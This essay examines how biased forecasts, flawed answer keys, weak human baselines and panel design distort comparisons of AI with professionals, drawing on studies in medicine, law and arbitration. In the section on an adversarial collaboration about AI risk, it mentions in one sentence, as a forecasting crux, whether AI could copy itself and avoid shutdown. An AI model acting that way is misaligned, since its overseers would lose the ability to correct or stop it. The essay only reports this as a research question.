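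Forecasting one year ahead is also much easier. Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every year and has just risen from 4 to 8. A forecaster who expects it to keep rising by 4 a year predicts 12 for next year, which isn't far from the true figure of 16. But she also predicts that it will take 14 years to reach 64, when it will actually take three. Such errors would affect specialists too. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers moved their forecast of when machines would outperform people at every task from 2060 to 2047, after moving it by only one year in the previous six.

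Researchers could isolate the effect of having a stake in a field by asking two professions to forecast AI progress in both of their fields. Suppose radiologists expect AI to pass a radiology test in eight years and a legal test in five, while lawyers expect six and nine. The radiologists' forecast is two years later than the lawyers' for radiology, and the lawyers' is four years later for law. On average, each profession adds three years for its own field. This average excludes the lawyers' greater pessimism about AI in general and any real difference in difficulty between the tests.

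The extra three years could still reflect knowledge of the work, and we will know whether they were justified only when AI passes the tests. If they weren't, researchers would need to know how familiar each respondent was with current AI to explain the error. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a survey of German tax advisers, asked whether they had heard of or used particular AI products for their profession, and how often they used them. If advisers who use AI every week expect as little of it as colleagues who have never tried it, ignorance is probably not the cause, and their stake in the outcome becomes a more plausible explanation.

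## Can the answer key or the human baseline distort the result?

A test can give AI the wrong score even when no rater is biased. Every score depends on a *reference standard*, the answer key or outcome used to judge what is correct. Evaluators also need a *human baseline*, the measured performance of people on the same task, to interpret the score. In professional work, the answer key is often a record of what practitioners decided, so it contains their mistakes.

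### A key with mistakes in it

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Practitioners wrote the answer key, and it is wrong on 100 questions, though nobody knows which. An AI system is right 98% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the key's. The practitioners taking the test are right 92% of the time. They had the same training as the people who wrote the key and share 50 of its 100 errors.

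An answer earns a mark if it matches the key. It matches when both are right, but also when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The AI's errors are independent of the key's, so the probabilities multiply:

AI's score = (0.98 × 0.90) + (0.02 × 0.10) = 0.882 + 0.002 = 88.4%

The practitioners' errors aren't independent of the key's. The practitioners are wrong on 80 questions and the key is wrong on 100, and they give the same wrong answer on 50. At least one of them is therefore wrong on 130 questions, and both are right on the other 870. The practitioners get marks for those 870 and for the 50 shared errors, which match the key, so they score 920, or 92%.

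| | Both right | Both wrong | Only the key wrong | Only the test-taker wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 882 | 2 | 98 | 18 | 88.4% |
| Practitioners | 870 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 92.0% |

The practitioners make four times as many mistakes as the AI and still beat it by 3.6 points. A system that never made a mistake would lose to them too, with 90%. In general,

score = 1 − *k* − *e* + 2*s*

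where *k* is the key's error rate, *e* is the test-taker's, and *s* is the share of questions on which both are wrong. If the practitioners' errors were also independent of the key's, *s* would be 0.8% and they would score 83.6%. They draw level with the AI once *s* reaches 3.2%.

A flawed key does less harm when one side is much better. An AI that was right only 80% of the time would score 74%, and the practitioners would rightly win. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, make the same point about document search, where comparing an already very accurate method with a key mostly measures how well it reproduces the key's flaws.

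The key can also make AI look more accurate than it is. Developers often train systems on practitioners' past decisions, so a system may learn their mistakes too. If its only errors were the same 100 wrong answers that are in the key, it would score 100% but be right only 90% of the time.

One remedy is to have an independent expert recheck every answer that differs from the key. In the example, the AI differs from the key on 116 questions, and the key is wrong on 98 of them. If the expert makes no mistakes and rechecks both sides' differing answers, the AI scores 98.1% and the practitioners 92.1%, which is close to their true scores. But if the expert rechecks only the practitioners' differing answers, the practitioners score 97% and the AI 93.2%.

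### Heart tracings

Doctors had computer programs to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, long before modern AI. One way to test such a program is to measure how often it agrees with doctors. Landelius and Nordgren (1979), in *Evaluation of a Computer Programme for Interpretation of 12-lead Electrocardiograms*, found that experienced readers essentially agreed with a program on 83.5% of 493 tracings. This figure is useful to a hospital that wants a program to read ECGs as its doctors do, but it can't show whether the program or the readers were right about the other tracings.

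*The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreulima and colleagues, 1991) used a better answer key. In each of its 1,220 cases, doctors had established the patient's condition without relying on the ECG. Some patients had had heart attacks, some had thickened heart muscle, and 382 were controls. Nine programs and eight cardiologists interpreted the ECGs.

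The median program was right in 69.7% of cases and the median cardiologist in 76.3%, though the best programs nearly matched the best cardiologists. The cardiologists did better at detecting every disorder for which the study gives separate figures. For example, they detected 71.7% of heart attacks affecting the lower wall of the heart, while the programs detected 58.8%.

The cardiologists therefore kept their lead when scored against a key that their own readings had not shaped. If the key had consisted of cardiologists' readings, a sceptic could have attributed that lead to shared errors. The independent key also showed how often the cardiologists were wrong. Some of their errors probably occurred because a tracing doesn't always reveal what is wrong with a heart. The scores don't measure the performance of current software. *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs*, a later comparison,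 notes that the programs in the older studies are no longer available.

Independent evidence takes a lot of work to collect, because someone has to examine each patient by other means. In *Diagnostic interpretation of electrocardiograms in population-based research*, De Bruyne, Kors and colleagues later assessed a program and research physicians by comparing both with cardiologists.

### Lawyers reading documents

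In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other's requests. Large companies may have millions to search, and many lawyers long thought it safest to have a lawyer look at every one. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, set out to show that checking every document by hand was a poor standard.

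Researchers score such reviews on two measures. *Recall* is the share of the relevant documents that the review finds, and *precision* is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. They combine the two as

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

which is low if either measure is low. A review with 40% recall and 60% precision has an F1 of 48%.

An earlier study by Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot shows how much the answer key can affect a score. Two teams of professional reviewers went through 5,000 documents from a set that a company had already searched for the US Department of Justice. When the teams disagreed, a senior lawyer ruled on who was right. Grossman and Cormack calculated that the first team's decisions had an F1 of 68% against a key based on those rulings, while the same decisions had an F1 of 28% against the company's original selection.

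Neither answer key was reliable. The first counted every decision on which the two teams agreed as correct, so it hid any mistakes they shared. The second came from an earlier manual review, which may also have contained mistakes. Two automated services scored 34% and 38% against the second key, compared with 28% and 27% for the human teams. Grossman and Cormack considered this inconclusive because the services' lead was small compared with the effect of changing the key.

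Better evidence came from a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It used 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Law students or professional reviewers assessed a sample for each document request. Separately, teams using software produced the documents they thought relevant, after people had read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection. A senior lawyer wrote the guidelines for each request and ruled on any assessment that a team appealed.

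| Request concerned | Manual reviewers | Recall, manual | Recall, with software | F1, manual | F1, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Law students | 75.6% | 77.8% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| An accounting standard | Law students | 79.9% | 67.3% | 40.0% | 76.4% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 25.2% | 86.5% | 16.7% | 76.9% |
| Destroying documents | Professionals | 36.9% | 76.2% | 30.2% | 80.1% |
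| Football and gambling | Professionals | 79.0% | 76.1% | 83.7% | 82.8% |

The software's average lead in F1, 80% against 36%, came mostly from precision, and its lead in average recall was not statistically significant. The two methods did equally well on the football topic, so the size of the lead depended heavily on what the lawyers were looking for.

Some faults in the answer key favoured the manual reviewers, and others favoured the teams. Assessments that no team appealed stood as correct, so the reviewers got credit for any mistakes that nobody noticed. But the teams could argue their appeals, while nobody argued for the reviewers. The next year the organisers hid the teams' arguments from the senior lawyers, and the share of appeals that succeeded fell from 78% to 38%. The arguments may have helped the lawyers notice things they would have missed, or may simply have been persuasive.

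Grossman and Cormack had a stake too. Cormack had helped to build the system behind four of the five software results, and they chose two of the eleven teams that seemed most likely to prove their point. They disclosed this selection and corrected for it statistically, and the software's lead remained highly statistically significant. Grossman was also a practising lawyer, arguing that a machine was better than her profession believed.

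Grossman and Cormack's article inspired the information scientist William Webber's paper "Re-examining the Effectiveness of Manual Review", according to a post quoted in Durusau's *How accurate can manual review be?* (2011). Webber found that some of the human reviewers had higher recall and precision than the best system on some tasks. OrcaTec (2012), which sold document review software, acknowledged this but replied that the study's methods left the cause of those differences unclear. Webber's finding weakens the human baseline, though it doesn't vindicate manual review in general. A client who could identify the best reviewers and hire only them might do much better than 36%.

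The two sides also disagreed about whether the reviewers had made mistakes at all. According to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), Grossman and Cormack blamed human error for reviewers' inconsistency, while Webber and others thought relevance itself was fuzzy. Grossman and Cormack had examined 211 relevant documents that the professional reviewers missed on two of the requests. They classed 65% as inarguable errors and only 4% as debatable. In one of the inarguable errors, a reviewer had marked an email irrelevant to a request about destroying documents, although its sender planned to be "shredding" until 11am. But Grossman and Cormack did the classifying themselves, and in the remaining 31% the reviewer's reading was reasonable until one consulted the senior lawyer's guidelines.

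If relevance is partly a matter of opinion, no answer key can be fully right, and a score measures agreement with whoever wrote the key. Even one person's opinion may not be stable. Cormack and Grossman studied Roger Christman, a Virginia state archivist who had sorted 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration into public records and the rest. More than two years later he judged 2,798 of them again without seeing his earlier decisions, and disagreed with himself on 901. The 2,798 weren't a simple random sample, so his rate of disagreement across all the emails may have been quite different. He then judged the 901 a third time to produce a final answer key. Measured against that key, software trained on his original decisions would have let him find as many of the records as his original review did, with fewer false hits.

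### Breast cancer screening

In cancer screening, a patient's later health can correct the answer key. Breast cancer diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next one is called an interval cancer. The screening probably missed it or it grew quickly. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, used interval cancers to judge AI in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women.

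The researchers randomly assigned each woman to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the extra detections didn't come from more false alarms.

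Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 for women screened without it. That is 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was mainly designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

Even this answer key can't show whether the extra cancers found with AI would ever have caused harm. The percentages imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and about 5.0 without, a gain of about 1.4, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up before the next screening. Chance may explain some of the mismatch. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers would have appeared later or never, and finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble doesn't benefit the patient. Somewhat reassuringly, the gain was in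 invasive cancers and not in those that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue, which are more likely to be harmless.

A profession determined to obstruct AI would probably not have helped run this trial. Radiologists read the mammograms in both groups, though the AI reduced how much they had to read. Kristina Lång, who led the research, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that AI support lets breast imagers detect more cancers safely and efficiently. But these radiologists may have had little to lose. ecancer reports that the researchers thought AI would be especially useful where health workers are scarce, and a radiologist with too many images to read can welcome help without fearing for her job. The trial also tested AI as an assistant rather than a replacement.

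### Which cases and which mistakes

The choice of cases can also change the result. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's diagnostic system on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes such cases because they are difficult and instructive. None of the patients was healthy or had only a harmless complaint, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there.

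The system's lead over physicians, about 80% to 20%, might not hold for ordinary patients. The study had no routine cases, but suppose, using invented figures, that the system were right on 90% of routine cases and physicians on 97%. In a clinic where one patient in a hundred is a puzzle, physicians would then be right about 96% of the time and the system about 90%. The system would do better overall only if more than about 10% of patients were puzzles. A company can therefore make its system look better with a test full of rare diseases, and a profession can make it look worse by testing only physical examinations or conversations with frightened patients, even if both tests are accurate for the cases they include.

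Evaluators may also count mistakes differently depending on who makes them, and often they never measure the human mistakes. In a study by Blair and Maron that Grossman and Cormack describe, skilled paralegals searched for documents until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found only 20%. If a law firm demands proof of a program's recall without measuring its paralegals' recall, it will see only the program's failures. MYCIN's developers similarly set a 90% target for their program before measuring how well any specialists performed.

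An AI's mistakes can look worse than practitioners' mistakes because some are absurd. Suppose that 2 of the 20 mistakes the AI makes in the first example are absurd ones that no practitioner would make, while the practitioners make 80 ordinary mistakes. An evaluator who fails any system for one absurd mistake will reject the AI. If the evaluator instead counts each absurd mistake as ten ordinary ones, the AI's total is 18 + (2 × 10) = 38, less than half of the practitioners' 80. The practitioners do better only if each absurd mistake counts as more than 31 ordinary ones.

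A high weight on absurd answers can be justified. Such an answer might kill someone, and a flaw in an AI system may recur in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients. But the weight should reflect the harm to the patient, apply to people's answers as well, and be set before anyone sees the results.

### Doctors without their books

A weak human baseline makes AI look better than it is. The "experienced physicians" in Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* were 21 doctors with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues barred them from using outside resources.

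The researchers imposed the ban because the cases were online, where a physician with a search engine might have found the published answer, and because they wanted to measure what physicians could do unaided. The first reason is sound, but it doesn't justify withholding every other resource. They could have supplied textbooks and a medical database that excluded the journal, or used unpublished cases.

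*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised the ban and also called 21 physicians too few for broad conclusions about human diagnosis. The objection to the sample size is weaker, because the physicians made 764 diagnoses between them and even the best was right only 41% of the time. A larger sample of generalists would probably not have closed the 60-point gap, but specialists might have narrowed it considerably, since a generalist would normally refer many of these patients to one.

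The physicians may also have hurried. They had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and the physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

The system worked somewhat like a team, with one AI model playing five doctors, including one who kept a list of likely diagnoses and another who argued against the favourite. Nori and colleagues themselves asked whether it was fairer to compare the system with one physician or with a hospital's whole team. The choice could make a large difference. If five physicians each had an independent 20% chance of solving a case, at least one of them would solve it 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time. A real team of generalists would do worse, because a case that baffles one often baffles the rest, and they would still have to recognise the right answer. A team with the right specialists could do better.

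The critics have therefore shown that the fourfold lead overstates the AI's advantage over normal hospital practice, but they haven't shown that the advantage would disappear. The right baseline depends on what the AI would replace, and in a remote clinic that may be one generalist with no specialist to call.

The study's marking was stronger than its human baseline. OpenAI's o3 model judged whether each diagnosis matched the published one. The leading version of Microsoft's system was also built on o3, so the judge might have missed the same things as the system it was marking. Nori and colleagues compared o3's marks with those of in-house physicians on 112 diagnoses, half from the system and half from people. They found few disagreements, and in most of them o3 was too strict.

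### Building a stronger baseline

The critics could object to Microsoft's baseline because Nori and colleagues described it in detail, which developers don't always do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI systems have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge, asks developers to report how many people were in the baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports by three AI developers against the standard and found that the developers gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and a few not at all.

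*Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers the answer key as well as the baseline. It asks evaluators to define what counts as correct, explain why the key is valid, and calibrate their baselines before the main test. These disclosures let readers judge which way a bad key or baseline would skew the result, though they don't fix the key or baseline itself.

Some recent tests have given people better conditions. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests the ability to predict experimental results, matched experts to questions in their own fields. Like the AI models, the experts answered once unaided and once with background material. Comparing the two rounds shows how much of a gap is due to missing information, although the experts may also have improved in the second round because they had already thought about the questions.

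*TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. For comparison, it paid 24 researchers to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They then had the same time limit, computing power and AI coding assistant as the systems, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. That restriction makes sense for comparing human judgement with a machine's, but an employer deciding whether to replace a researcher would want to know how well the researcher does with AI's help.

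At least two people attempted each *TasteVal* task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Microsoft's headline comparison instead used the average physician, who scored less than half as well as the best one. Using the best attempt keeps the baseline from being too low when someone has a bad day, but it can make AI look worse than a typical expert. If a system and two experts were equally good, the better of the experts' two attempts would beat the system's about two times in three, only because the experts had two attempts and the system had one.

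## How should a balanced evaluation panel be built?

Whoever chooses the cases, the answer key and the human baseline can bias a test without misreporting any scores. A *balanced panel* is meant to stop any one interest from making those choices alone. It is an evaluation group that includes people with opposed interests, gives none of them control over the result, and agrees on the rules before seeing any data. Standards bodies, governments and medical institutions already have rules for composing similar groups, though those rules rest on different ideas about where bias comes from.

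### Existing rules

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write many US technical standards. Under ANSI's requirements (2025), a safety-standard committee has traditionally counted as balanced if "no single interest category constitutes more than one-third of the membership". On other standards, no category may have a majority. Organisers must consider at least producers, users and a general-interest category, and can add others, such as labour or insurers. They usually classify members by the business interests of their employer or sponsor.

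These limits are less strict than they appear. If a committee is unbalanced, its organisers have to try to recruit more members, but nobody has to check whether one interest dominates until someone complains in writing.

ANSI's approach is based on the idea that bias comes from financial interests and that a cap on seats can contain it. It also treats nearly everyone as having an interest. ANSI wrote, in reply to a question about its rules, that even technical experts represent an interest and that "someone is paying for their participation", so a committee can't consist entirely of general-interest members. President Reagan's 1981 task force on airline crews, which had no members from unions, airlines or manufacturers, might not have qualified under those rules.

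ANSI's categories describe roles in a market, which is a problem for judging AI because a doctor is both a user of a diagnostic system and its competitor. Organisers could seat practising doctors as users, a medical association as labour and a doctor-owned clinic as a provider, and stay within the one-third limit even though most members would stand to lose if the system did well. A panel on AI should therefore group its members by which verdict would benefit them.

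The US rule for committees that advise the federal government is vaguer. The *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2013), as published by the General Services Administration, requires membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. It also requires safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members. The act sets no numbers, and courts have been reluctant to supply any. Six consumer and senior citizens' groups sued because a committee on food microbiology had no consumer representatives. The trial court dismissed the case because the groups had no specific evidence that the committee neglected their views, according to Judge Edwards's partial dissent in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, and the groups also lost on appeal.

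Balancing a panel's points of view can miss shared financial interests, because two doctors can disagree about AI and still have the same income at risk. In 2004 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, criticised agencies for appointing experts as "representatives" of their fields, which exempted those experts from a review for conflicts of interest.

Medicine has a stricter rule. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), the US Institute of Medicine advised that people with conflicts of interest, such as specialists who earn much of their income from the service under review, should be at most a minority of a guideline panel and should not chair it. The institute allowed these specialists to take part because a panel may need their knowledge. Li similarly found that excluding interested reviewers from grant committees would lose useful knowledge. The rule works only if organisers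 can find enough qualified people without conflicts to form a majority.

### Opposed biases need not cancel

A panel with equal numbers on each side can still be biased, because one side may lean further than the other. Suppose practitioners mark an AI system 1.0 point too low, developers' nominees mark it 0.6 points too high, and disinterested members get it right on average. The table shows the resulting bias for two panels of nine.

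| Panel | Practitioners (−1.0) | Developers' nominees (+0.6) | Disinterested (0) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 3 | 3 | 3 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Mostly practitioners | 6 | 1 | 2 | −0.60 | −1.0 |

In the first panel, the median is better than the mean because disinterested members occupy the middle positions. If the practitioners' bias grew to −3.0, the median would stay at 0, while the mean would fall to −0.8. In the second panel, the median is worse because a practitioner occupies the middle position. The median also reflects any bias that the disinterested members share. If they have a general dislike of machines and lean −0.5, the first panel's median will also be −0.5.

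The panel should therefore report each group's average as well as a pooled result. In both panels above, practitioners would average 1.0 point below the disinterested members, and developers' nominees 0.6 points above them. Giving the three averages equal weight produces a bias of −0.13 in both cases, so a side gains nothing from having extra members on the panel. Readers can also see how much the verdict depends on the panel's membership, though the gaps don't show which group is right, and three people are a poor sample of a profession.

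Voting rules can undo a balance of seats. Under an example rule from ANSI, a standard passes if most members vote and at least two-thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, are in favour. On a committee of nine, three opponents can't block a standard that the other six support. But if one of the six abstains, the vote is five to three, or 62.5% in favour, and the standard fails, so a group within the one-third limit can block it.

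### Experts and the side that hired them

Partisan members may not notice their own bias. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sexual offenders' risk of reoffending. The experts had attended a two-day training workshop and thought they were doing real consulting work. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. After meeting a lawyer, each expert scored the same four case files using two standard instruments.

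Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen expert on the prosecution side would score an offender higher than one on the defence side about 73% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, not everyone showed the bias. The bias was clearer on the less standardised instrument, a checklist of psychopathic traits, so a panel has good reason to define errors precisely.

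Bias can affect an expert's reasons without changing the score. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 people with training in assessing witnesses a summary of a child abuse case. Participants' ratings of the child's credibility didn't differ significantly by who had supposedly hired them, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the child's side. Half of the participants had to compare explanations in a structured table designed for intelligence analysts, but this didn't reduce the slant. More than half were students and the pay was a few euros, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts who depend on a client. It suggests that panel members should publish their reasons, and that a debiasing exercise can't replace careful selection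 of members.

Some experts take sides before anyone hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Of these, 140 would accept death penalty cases from the defence, the prosecution or the court, and 42 would accept none. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. An open call for doctors to judge AI could similarly attract enthusiasts and determined opponents but few doctors who are indifferent.

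International arbitration resembles a balanced panel more closely. Companies and states often take disputes to a private tribunal of three. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides or their appointees choose the chair. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, gave arbitration professionals a hypothetical case, told only some of them which party had appointed them, and asked who should pay the costs. Among 266 participants, those who knew were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*.

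Hiding who appointed a panel member prevents loyalty to the appointing party, but that party can still choose someone who already agrees with it. On an AI panel, an intermediary could contact nominees without telling them who had proposed them, but this wouldn't remove any loyalty a doctor has to her own profession.

Catherine Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator*, defends partisan appointments, arguing that partisans make sure a tribunal hears both sides, counterbalance each other and disrupt groupthink. She also repeats a fair criticism of Puig and Strezhnev's experiment, that answering a short survey is very different from working on a case for two or three years.

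Real disputes between investors and states provide evidence for both views. One researcher found that nearly all dissents by party-appointed arbitrators favoured the party that had appointed them. Puig put the share at 65%, with the rest unclear. But tribunals were unanimous in 78% of the first researcher's cases and about 84% of Puig's. Rogers takes this as evidence against the worst suspicions about party-appointed arbitrators. However, some arbitrators may avoid dissenting because dissenters later receive fewer appointments as chair.

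A panel with equal numbers of partisans and no neutral member is riskier, because the side with the more loyal appointees has the advantage. In 1903 the United States and Britain each appointed three members to a tribunal on the boundary between Alaska and Canada. One of the Americans, Elihu Root, was the serving Secretary of War, and President Roosevelt privately told the American members what result he wanted. The Americans voted together, one of the British appointees joined them, and Canada lost most of its claim.

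### Agreeing on the test beforehand

In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents design a test together and say in advance what each result would mean. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman used this method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001) to study a dispute about a famous puzzle. The puzzle describes Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and worried about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

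Daniel Kahneman thought people made this mistake because Linda resembles their idea of a feminist. Ralph Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, provided the wording was clear. Because "bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group, just as "friends and colleagues" can, he proposed "bank tellers and are feminists" instead. Kahneman predicted that people would still make the mistake with that wording. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

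Different people estimated the number for each description. In two of the three experiments they also judged unrelated "filler" categories, such as high school teachers.

| Average estimate out of 100 | One filler | No fillers | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

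Kahneman's prediction held with fillers and Hertwig's held without them, which neither had expected. They agreed that fillers encourage people to compare categories and that comparison makes the mistake more likely, but they still disagreed about why. Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation refuted, while Hertwig thought it still explained the experiment without fillers. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online record of replications, the replication supported Kahneman on Linda and found no support for the ambiguity explanation, but it found no mistake with a second character, James.

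The collaboration therefore narrowed the dispute but did not end it. Its rules may be more useful to an AI panel than its findings. Mellers and colleagues advise opponents to record in advance how they would interpret unwelcome results, to expect the first study to be inconclusive, and to let each side propose one more study. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other withdraws. The three researchers had thought their method was new, but they acknowledged in an erratum that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had used a similar one in 1988.

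In a larger attempt, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the 11 concerned participants were experts in the field. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

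The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little to this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received after the release of GPT-4.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

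The project's sceptics and concerned participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. They also agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives medians of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned for the chance of powerful AI by 2100. They mainly disagreed about what would follow, and eight weeks of discussion couldn't show who was right. A panel should have an easier job asking what a system can do now, because it can check the answer.

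### A protocol

A panel on AI capability could combine these lessons in eight steps.

1. Define the task, the conditions and what counts as an error. Leave the question of whether AI should be allowed to do the task to whoever has the authority to decide it.
2. Have each member write down what result would change her mind, and by how much.
3. Choose the cases and the human baseline jointly. Both sides approve the method of selection, then the chair draws cases at random so that nobody can pick favourites.
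4. Put human and AI work into the same format and mix them without labels.
5. Have every member score alone and submit the scores before any discussion.
6. Ask members to guess who produced each piece of work, and check whether they did better than chance.
7. Count doubtful cases once in the AI's favour and once against it, and report both results.
8. Publish the scores by group, the reasons and any dissents.

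The second step can reveal a member whose mind no evidence would change. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is as safe as doctors. She says that a pass would raise this to 60% and a fail would lower it to 10%. Her answers are consistent if she thinks a pass is 20% likely, since 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. If a member would stay at 20% whatever the result, the chair should ask her which test would change her estimate. There may be none, because her real objection is that machines should not do the work. It is better for the panel to learn this before the test.

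If the guesses in the sixth step show that members recognised the AI's work, the panel should treat the scores as labelled ratings.

### Why members should score alone

Discussion can change scores even when it adds no information. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues (*Social Influence among Experts*) ran an experiment with 277 medical school faculty members who were reviewing research proposals online. After scoring a proposal, most of the reviewers saw made-up scores presented as other reviewers' scores. They changed their own score in 47% of reviews, nearly always towards the made-up ones. In a control group that could also revise but saw no other scores, nobody changed a score.

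Reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* analysed two field experiments with 369 evaluators, probably including this experiment. It also found that critical scores had more influence than favourable ones, and that reviewers who saw low scores looked for weaknesses.

Open discussion could therefore lead an AI panel to understate a system's capability even if the seats are balanced. Suppose three of nine members give very good scores and three give very bad ones. If they revise by one point at the rates above, and the other three don't move on average, the panel's mean falls by (3 × 0.64 − 3 × 0.24) / 9, or about 0.13 points. This small drop could matter for a system close to the cutoff.

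Influence also depends on who is speaking. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that women changed their scores more often than men, and the most cited reviewers changed theirs less often than others. A famous professor could therefore affect the result more than other panelists do, even without making a persuasive argument.

Panels can still allow discussion. The made-up scores contained no information, whereas a real colleague may have noticed a dangerous drug interaction that everyone else missed. Members can discuss the cases after submitting their scores, then score again. If the panel publishes both rounds, readers can see what the discussion changed and whether the reasons for the changes were good.

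### Example: renewing prescriptions

Before an AI system renews prescriptions without a doctor, a panel could test it more thoroughly than Utah's pilot does. The example below uses invented results.

The panel has nine voting members. A medical association nominates two family doctors and a nurse practitioner who handle renewals. The developer nominates three clinicians. The three disinterested members are a salaried hospital pharmacist who never handles renewals, a university pharmacologist and a doctor who practises in another country. A statistician chairs the panel without a vote. The association and the developer choose her by striking names from a list until one is left. The state pays for the work, because a sponsor with a stake can get the answer it wants by choosing the question, as the rival port studies showed.

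The task is to decide whether to renew a common long-term medicine or refer the request to a doctor. The chair draws 2,000 past requests at random from several clinics, excluding controlled drugs. The human baseline is the doctors' original decisions, which they made under normal working conditions. The AI decides each request from the records available at the time.

The panel can compare the AI with the doctors by reviewing only the requests on which they disagreed, because a mistaken renewal that both made counts equally against both. Suppose the AI renewed 90 requests that the doctors referred, and the doctors renewed 70 that the AI referred. The panel judges these 160 renewals without knowing who made which, along with 140 chosen at random from those both made. The 140 show whether the AI and the doctors share a serious problem, which reviewing only the disagreements would miss.

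Each member marks each renewal safe or unsafe and gives a reason, and nobody may abstain. A verdict needs at least six votes, so a renewal is doubtful if the vote is five to four. No group of three can make a renewal doubtful without a vote from outside the group.

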